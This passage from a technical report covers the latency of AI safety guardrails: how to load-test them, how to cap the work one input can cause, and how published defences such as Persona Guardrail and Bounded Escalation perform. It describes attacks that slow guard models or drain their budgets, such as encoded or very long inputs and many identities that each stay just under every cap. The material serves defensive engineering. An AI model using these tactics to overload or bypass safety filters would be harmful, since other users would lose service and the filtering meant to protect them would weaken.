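Token counts matter because they don't depend on the hardware. If a guard usually generates five tokens but generates 2,000 for one input, it will probably do the same on a faster GPU, although the time will differ. Gu and colleagues note that published results are often incomparable because some give milliseconds and others give multiples, energy or token counts. An operator who records both time and tokens can compare a filter with more published results and estimate the effect of new hardware without repeating every test.

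### Arrival rates and coordinated omission

Whether a load test reveals queueing delays depends on how the testing program sends its requests.

Many simple test programs send a request and wait for the reply before sending the next. When a check gets stuck, such a program stops sending, so it never times the requests that real users would have made in the meantime, which would have waited longest. Engineers call this coordinated omission because the server's delays determine which requests the program leaves out.

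Suppose a tester plans to send ten requests a second for 100 seconds to a filter with one worker. Every check takes 10 ms except one, which takes ten seconds.

| | Program waits for each reply | Requests arrive at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 901 | 1,000 |
| Requests delayed | 1 | 111 |
| Mean | 21 ms | 569 ms |
| p99 | 10 ms | 9.1 s |
| Maximum | 10 s | 10 s |

Both columns measure the same filter. When requests arrive at a fixed rate, 110 of them queue behind the slow check, and the mean is 27 times as high as when the test program waits for each reply before sending the next request. The program that waits records only one slow result among 901, which a tester might dismiss.

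To avoid this, the tester should send each request at a time set in advance, whether or not earlier replies have arrived. Latency has to be measured from that scheduled time, because measuring from the actual sending time would again hide the delay whenever the testing program falls behind. The gaps between requests should vary at random, because real requests are not evenly spaced.

Waiting for each reply before sending the next request is the right method when the traffic comes from a fixed number of agents that each pause until their verdict arrives. The test should then run as many agents in parallel as the service normally has. Most services also receive new users and tasks at a rate that doesn't depend on the filter, so they also need a test that sends requests at a fixed rate.

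Useful arrival rates keep the filter busy about 40%, 60% and 80% of the time with ordinary traffic. Each run has to be long enough for queues to form. An easy check is to compare waiting times in the two halves of a run. If they are much longer in the second half, the queue may still have been growing, and the mean then depends mostly on when the test stopped.

One stuck check delays a whole group of queued requests, so their latencies are not independent. The 111 delayed requests in the example come from a single event, so they provide less information about the tail than 111 separate slow checks would. Several shorter runs with different random orders are more informative than one long run in a fixed order.

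### Raising the share of hostile traffic

Results for each class describe single inputs, but an operator also needs to know how many slow inputs the service can handle. To measure this, the tester starts with ordinary traffic and gradually replaces more of it with inputs from one hostile class. The tester keeps the number of requests per second constant, so that any change in latency comes from the content of the inputs.

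On an idle filter, the mean added latency rises linearly, while each percentile stays flat and then jumps, as in the Gate AI example.

When requests queue, latency climbs increasingly steeply as the share of slow checks grows. In the queueing example, where a single worker receives 8 requests a second, the mean wait is 1.3 seconds when 0.5% of checks take five seconds, and 12 seconds when 1.25% do. Beyond about 1.5%, the queue grows without limit, so a test at 0%, 10% and 20% would show only that the filter fails. Testing at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1%, with more points where the wait starts to rise, would show the share at which it fails.

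The tester should label each request as ordinary or hostile and calculate a separate mean and p99 for the ordinary ones. Otherwise, long checks on hostile inputs raise the overall figures, and it's unclear whether ordinary requests were delayed too. With these labels, the tester can also count ordinary requests that time out or that the service refuses because it is full. If the main model shares a GPU with the filter, the tester should also report the main model's response time.

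The smallest share of hostile traffic at which p99 latency for ordinary users misses the service's deadline can summarise the curve as a single number. That number applies only to one class of input at one arrival rate. For example, a filter that meets the deadline when 5% of traffic is encoded messages might miss it when 0.2% is very long documents.

### What published benchmarks measure

Three published studies give enough detail to compare with this procedure.

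| Study | Inputs timed | Hostile and benign times | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,805 benign; 100 to 1,000 in each of five attack sets | Separate | Means |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 100 in all | Mixed | Mean, median and p99 |
| Abdulkadir | 50 in each of three classes | Separate | Means |

The two studies that separate the classes seem to disagree, but they timed different things, so their results could both be true of the same filter. Abdulkadir timed only the check, which took 25% to 50% longer on hostile text. Wang and colleagues timed the whole response, which ends early when a filter blocks the request. They found that most input filters added little time under attack and some saved time.

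Guards that reason first were slow on both benign prompts and attacks. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, GuardReasoner, used as an input filter, was one of the two slowest set-ups on benign prompts, where most of the other guardrails added no more than half a second. It was the exception among input filters under attack.

Ahmed and colleagues drew their 100 prompts at random from a test set in which 56% were harmful. Their mean latency of 53 ms therefore applies to a service that receives more attacks than honest requests. If altered text takes longer to filter, this mean is too high for ordinary traffic and too low for an attack, and the paper gives no way to calculate a separate figure for each.

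None of the three studies reports latency at a set arrival rate or matches its hostile and benign texts by length. Zizzo and colleagues go further than the other two by recording throughput as well as time per request, and how each guardrail handles prompts of different lengths. Throughput measures how many requests a filter can finish in a given time, but not how long they wait when traffic is near that limit.

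*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published by Red Hat on 2 October, compares the company's guardrails with Jev decision models on safety performance, cost and latency. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* explains that decision models often read a text and all the questions about it in one pass, then return a probability for each option without writing any tokens. Answering therefore takes about as long as reading the input. For such a model, the main tests are long inputs and token inflation. A guard that writes its verdict also needs tests for unusually long output, so comparing only averages can miss the largest difference between the two designs.

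Combined scores can also hide slow checks. Wang and colleagues rank guardrails by the average of five scores, including one for delay. They calculate the delay score from OR-Bench, whose prompts are all harmless, so a filter that is slow only under attack loses no points for it. Ahmed and colleagues divide the share of attacks caught by the logarithm of the mean latency, so a filter that slows from 50 to 500 ms loses only about 37% of its score. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, leads its comparison of guard models with an accuracy score but lists latency separately. A separate latency figure is more useful to an operator with a fixed deadline.

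### A results table to copy

The table below uses invented figures to show how to report results for a two-stage filter that stops any check after two seconds of running time. Times run from the start of the check to the verdict, except in the last column. That column gives the p99 latency for ordinary users, including time in the queue, when that row's class makes up 10% of a steady load. The first row has no hostile traffic and is the baseline.

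Here the encoded texts have as many tokens as one of the controls but take nearly five times as long on average. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from the higher escalation rate, and a better tokeniser would not remove it. The long documents are harmless, but they triple the p99 for everyone else. The bottom row gives the proven limit, which holds only if the timer can interrupt every stage. An operator without such a limit should write "none" there.

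| Input class | Inputs | Median characters | Median tokens | Escalated | Timed out | Mean | p99 | Slowest | Ordinary users' p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 5% | 0% | 40 ms | 430 ms | 610 ms | 1.0 s |
| Encoded text | 1,000 | 1,200 | 700 | 60% | 0.3% | 330 ms | 600 ms | 2 s | 5.8 s |
| Control, equal characters | 1,000 | 1,200 | 300 | 6% | 0% | 51 ms | 470 ms | 640 ms | 1.0 s |
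| Control, equal tokens | 1,000 | 2,800 | 700 | 7% | 0% | 69 ms | 540 ms | 700 ms | 1.1 s |
| Long documents | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 8% | 0.5% | 260 ms | 1.4 s | 2 s | 3.3 s |
| Any input (proven limit) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 s | – |

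## How to cap the work an input can cause

Capping the work one input can cause protects a filter even when nobody can tell whether the input is hostile. Most caps also reject or cut short some legitimate requests, so an operator needs to know what each cap limits and which legitimate users it affects.

### Limits before and after a stage

In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cap. An admission cap limits what enters a stage, such as the number of tokens a guard model has to read, and an emission cap limits the results that leave it. An admission cap therefore always bounds the work that depends on input size, but an emission cap bounds the stage's work only if the stage stops as soon as it reaches the cap.

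Suppose a filter splits a long document into 200 windows, scores each one with a classifier and passes the five most suspicious to a second model. The limit of five keeps the second model's work small, but the classifier still processes all 200 windows. Capping the number of windows would limit the work of both models.

Gu and colleagues give an example from object detection, where a detector proposes many overlapping boxes and compares them to remove duplicates. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the maximum number of boxes a detector could return from 300 to 10. Under four latency attacks, the detector then returned 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. The lower count doesn't show that the detector became faster, because the software applied the limit after finishing the comparisons.

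A limit on output tokens caps the work of decoding, because a generative guard stops at the limit. But it doesn't limit prefill, the processing of the input. If a guard processes 10,000 input tokens a second and generates 50 output tokens a second, a limit of five output tokens keeps decoding to 100 ms, but a 100,000-token document still takes ten seconds to process. An input limit alone doesn't cap decoding, because even a short text can lead to long reasoning.

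The survey also describes runtime guards, which stop a stage after a set time. They limit the time directly, but when a guard stops a stage, the filter has already used that time and may have no verdict. An input that reaches a two-second limit occupies a worker for the full two seconds, which the filter avoids when it refuses an input for its size.

### Enforced limits and requests to be brief

A prompt, further training, or gpt-oss-safeguard's effort setting can shorten a guard's usual answer, but none of them can guarantee a maximum length. Gu and colleagues say the same of routing and statistical stopping rules, which reduce the expected work but don't cap it under attack.

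Such methods are worth combining with an enforced token limit. If training keeps most answers to about 50 tokens, a limit of 200 will rarely cut off a normal answer. The same limit on a guard that normally writes 300 tokens would cut off most of its answers. If the guard gives its verdict first, as ThinkGuard does, a cut-off answer loses only the explanation.

### The caps in the order an input meets them

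| Cap | What it bounds | Honest users it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes or characters | Cleaning, pattern matching and tokenising | People who paste long documents |
| Decoding depth and total decoded size | Extra texts to scan | Developers who paste nested encoded data, such as raw emails with attachments |
| Linear-time patterns and tokeniser | How fast the time grows with length | None directly |
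| Size in tokens | Reading by the guard | Speakers of languages that need more tokens, and people who paste code |
| Number of windows | Passes through a classifier | The same people, and anyone with a long document |
| Escalations per source | Use of the expensive stage | Heavy users, people who share a network address, and people who write about sensitive subjects |
| Output tokens | Writing by the guard | People whose texts need a long analysis |
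| Total time per request | All stages and the queue | Anyone with a difficult text, and anyone who arrives at a busy time |

The size limit has to come before every other step. Counting bytes is safer than counting characters, because many tokenisers can't produce more tokens than a text has bytes. With these tokenisers, a limit of 4,096 bytes guarantees at most 4,096 tokens, but it also restricts English writers to about 1,000 tokens of ordinary prose. Using a looser byte limit to protect the tokeniser and a separate token limit to protect the guard causes less harm.

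A token limit is much stricter for some languages than for others. About 16,000 characters of English fit within a 4,096-token limit. GPT-4's 2023 tokeniser used 15 times as many tokens for Shan as for English to encode the same content, so a Shan writer would reach the limit with the equivalent of about 1,100 English characters.

A limit on decoding depth works well against repeated guessing. In the earlier example with three decoders, stopping after two rounds instead of four cuts the extra texts from 120 to 12. A depth limit doesn't control how much text decompression produces, so the filter also needs a limit on the total decoded size. It has to check that limit while decompressing, because by the time decompression finishes it has already done the work.

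Linear-time patterns and tokenisers are the best first step, since users lose nothing. They also allow a higher size limit, because the worst-case processing time no longer grows quadratically with input length.

Once every stage has a cap, an operator can add up the worst-case time. Suppose a filter accepts at most 4,096 tokens. These fill eight windows of the larger Prompt Guard model, which takes about 92 ms per window, or 0.74 seconds in sequence. If the filter escalates the text to a generative guard with the speeds above, the guard takes 0.41 seconds to read it and up to one second to write its answer, which is capped at 50 tokens. The total is about 2.1 seconds, plus cleaning and tokenising. A three-second limit on running time should therefore stop a check only if something has gone wrong, such as another program competing for the GPU. Without the cap on output, 3,000 tokens of reasoning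 would add a minute.

One way to choose the caps is to measure ordinary traffic. TrackShield, a defence for object tracking that Gu and colleagues describe, sets each cap at the 99th percentile of the counts in benign video. A filter could do the same, but each cap would affect about 1% of ordinary inputs, so five caps could affect up to 5% if they catch different ones.

### Persona Guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a guard that Uber runs in front of its customer-facing agents. It checks whether each request falls within the agent's job, then checks the agent's answer in a second call. The guard is a language model with 30 billion parameters, of which about three billion are active for each token.

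The guard writes one token, either "allow" or "block", so an input can't make it generate long reasoning. Its input limit is 4,096 tokens, and the system rejects longer prompts before they reach a GPU, so they can't delay other users' requests. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7% were under 1,000 tokens and 2.1% were over the limit.

Pal and colleagues measured the guard's latency at loads from 5 to 50 requests a second. The median stayed between 19 and 25 ms and the p90 between 57 and 61 ms, within their target of 100 ms. The p99 rose from 77 to 104 ms, passing 100 ms at 30 requests a second. These times cover the model call on a single accelerator, without network or application overhead. In their comparison of candidate models, the same model had a median of 95 ms, so an operator who uses the same design with other serving software may not get the same speed.

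The input limit may be the part of the guard that hurts legitimate users most. Pal and colleagues report that the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests in production. If most of the oversized prompts are harmless, the limit turns away more legitimate requests than the guard's mistakes do.

The latency target also affected which model Uber chose. A slower candidate, with a median latency of 150 ms, let through 7% of a general set of attack prompts, while the chosen model let through 15%. But the slower model also approved slightly fewer harmless requests (96% to 99%, compared with 99% to 100%), so speed was not the only reason for the choice.

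In their attack tests, Pal and colleagues measured wrong verdicts but not delays. Still, the two token limits apply to every input, so they don't depend on recognising an attack. The remaining delay comes mainly from reading up to 4,096 tokens and from waiting behind other requests.

### Bounded Escalation

Limits on single requests don't stop an attacker from sending many requests that all reach the expensive stage. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues designed Bounded Escalation to contain their own GateDrain attack, which pushes images from a small local model to a shared cloud server. The defence doesn't try to recognise hostile images. It combines four rules:

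- Each source has an allowance of escalations. It can save up to five and gains 0.69 a second, so it can use at most 46 in the first minute.
- Users who have not logged in can join the cloud queue only while fewer than 32 of its 64 places are taken.
- Logged-in users go first, although they don't interrupt an image that the server is already processing.
- An optional global allowance covers everyone who has not logged in. They can save up to 20 escalations between them and gain about 15 a second.

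If a request has no allowance left or finds no place in the queue, the user gets the small model's answer.

The global allowance is needed because an attacker can use many identities. In the main test, the attacker had 250 identities, and each escalated an image once every ten seconds on average. None came near its own limit, but together they sent the cloud server 25 images a second. The server could handle about 36 a second, including those from honest users.

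| Defence | p99, logged-in users | p99, all honest users | Honest requests rejected, users not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Allowance per source only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for logged-in users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| First three rules | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All four rules | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The full defence cut p99 latency for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms, nearly all of it due to the global allowance. But with that allowance, the system rejected 52.1% of legitimate escalations from users who had not logged in, up from 2.8% without it. The p99 excludes these rejections because it covers only requests that the cloud server accepted. Attackers' requests still took up 59% of the server's work, compared with 69% without the global allowance.

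When the system rejected an escalation, the user still got an answer, but a less accurate one. The researchers estimate that accuracy for all honest users fell from 89.7% with no defence to 85.5%. The equivalent in a text filter would be to accept the first check's verdict, which is a more serious loss because the filter escalates exactly those texts that the first check could not classify confidently. An attacker could use up the global allowance and then send a harmful request that gets only the first check.

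If nearly all of a service's users log in, it could leave out the global allowance, since the first three rules already kept the p99 for logged-in users at 77 ms. A service open to anonymous users has to accept long waits, reject many requests, or buy more capacity.

The figures come from a simulated queue and an image classifier. Each image took the cloud server about the same time, so counting escalations measured work well. Texts vary much more in processing time, and a filter that counts only requests would treat 50 tokens the same as 4,000. It would be better to limit the number of tokens that the second stage reads and writes for each source.

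### Limits based on past use

*PD³F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits users according to how much work their earlier requests caused. Each user has a separate queue and a reputation score. After a request finishes, the system compares its running time, GPU use and length with those of ordinary requests. An unusual, resource-heavy request lowers the user's score, and the system serves users with higher scores first.

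The score also sets a soft limit on the length of answers to the user, between twice the average length and the system's maximum. Past that limit, the software makes the end-of-answer token increasingly likely, especially if the model has started to repeat itself.

The researchers simulated this on six models, with ten users who sent five requests each in the main tests. Under one attack, the system completed honest requests at a rate nearly 500% higher than when it served requests in order of arrival, and about 200% higher than when it served users in turn. The 500% figure is the best case against the weakest alternative, since taking turns already prevents one user from filling the queue.

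Zhang and colleagues say that the system performs comparably to the simpler methods when there is no attack. For five of the six models, throughput was between 5% lower and 24% higher than when requests ran in order of arrival. For the largest Llama model, it was about 40% lower, so an operator should measure throughput on ordinary traffic first.

The system can detect that a request needs a lot of computation only after running it. New users start with a full score, which allows the maximum output length, so attackers have a reason to keep opening new accounts. Zhang and colleagues built the system for main models, not guards. If a guard reasons before giving its verdict, cutting its output short could remove the verdict.

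### Taking the filter off the waiting path

Caps limit how slow a check can be. Several designs instead try to keep the check from delaying the user, or have it do a nearly fixed amount of work.

Running the check in parallel with the main model hides the check's ordinary latency, but the user still has to wait if an input slows the check so much that it finishes after the model.

Pal and colleagues rule out running their checks asynchronously with the agent. But an agent could still draft its next step during the check if the software holds back every tool call until the verdict arrives.

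**Separate worker pools.** Uber's design uses ordinary processors to receive and route requests, and a separate pool of GPU workers to run the guard. The operator can enlarge either pool without enlarging the other, but idle workers in one can't take work from the other. If the operator adds a pool for long texts, honest users with long documents share it with the attackers.

About 93% of the input tokens in Uber's guard are instructions and policy text that every request shares. The server processes this text once and caches the result, so it usually processes only the remaining 7% for each new request.

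Caching the shared text makes ordinary checks much faster but helps little with long new messages. Suppose the shared text has 930 tokens, a typical message has 70, and the limit is 4,096 tokens, which leaves room for a message of 3,166. Caching raises the ratio between the tokens the guard must process for the longest message and for a typical one from about 4 to about 45. The longest check still becomes slightly faster, but an operator who has reduced capacity to match the faster ordinary checks will have less to spare for long ones.

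A filter can also store verdicts and reuse them for identical texts, such as a web page that many agents read. Changing one character requires a new check, and the operator has to discard the stored verdicts whenever the policy changes.

The probe that Khatri and colleagues built itself does a fixed amount of computation, because it receives 4,096 numbers from the main model's last layer however long the text is.

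The probe has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% as many as the model it reads. The probe scored an F1 of 83.5 on the AEGIS 2.0 test set, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard, a guard with seven billion parameters. On BeaverTails, the probe scored 82.7, while the best guard in the comparison scored 89.9.

The probe's highest score, 99.1 on WildJailbreak, is weak evidence of how it performs under attack, because Khatri and colleagues used only the plain requests in that collection and left out the jailbreaks. They leave tests of adversarial robustness to future work. A probe also can't run until the main model has processed the text, so even a blocked request requires a prefill on the main model, which is usually much larger than a guard. Long texts therefore still need an input limit.

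Latent-reasoning guards such as RealGuard also limit reasoning by design, but they run as separate models and still have to read the whole input.

### Do the caps add up?

A hard token budget makes other users wait far less, as in the queueing example. Zhou and colleagues object that it only changes the kind of failure, but this is true only for the request that hits the limit.

Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just under the cap at every stage and still overload the service. In the worked example above, one check could take about 2.1 seconds without exceeding any cap. Twenty such checks in one agent task would take about 43 seconds, not counting time in the queue.

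A stage without a cap can also undo the benefit of capping the others. TrackShield's caps alone cut tracking time under attack from 140 ms to 13 ms. But when its developers applied them to a different tracker, an earlier step without a cap took about 10.85 of the total 10.94 seconds. A filter that strictly limits its guard model but not decompression would have the same weakness.

An operator can reduce both problems by giving each request or agent task a single token allowance, shared by all its model calls, that covers both reading and writing. If a text takes many windows to read, fewer tokens are then left for written reasoning. The steps before tokenising still need their own limits. Long legitimate tasks will sometimes use up the allowance, and the operator must then decide whether to extend it or stop the task.

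There is little evidence on how well such combinations work. Gu and colleagues count a test as end to end only if hostile inputs pass through at least two different kinds of stage and the test measures both resource use and the final outcome for the system. They found no defence that had passed such a test. The first direct evidence they found that an admission cap works against a published latency attack comes from TrackShield, and they found none for language-model services.

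They also say that nobody has tested the defences they reviewed against a latency attacker who adapts to them, which is slightly too strong, because Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested Bounded Escalation against attackers who knew its limits. These attackers used up to 2,500 identities, kept each one near its allowance, or alternated between bursts and pauses. The p99 latency for logged-in users stayed below 90 ms, and the attackers never got more than 59% of the server's work. But they changed only the timing and source of their requests, while an attacker on a text filter could also make each request take more work to process.

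An operator can run a smaller test of this kind by extending the load test with harmless documents that come close to several caps at once.
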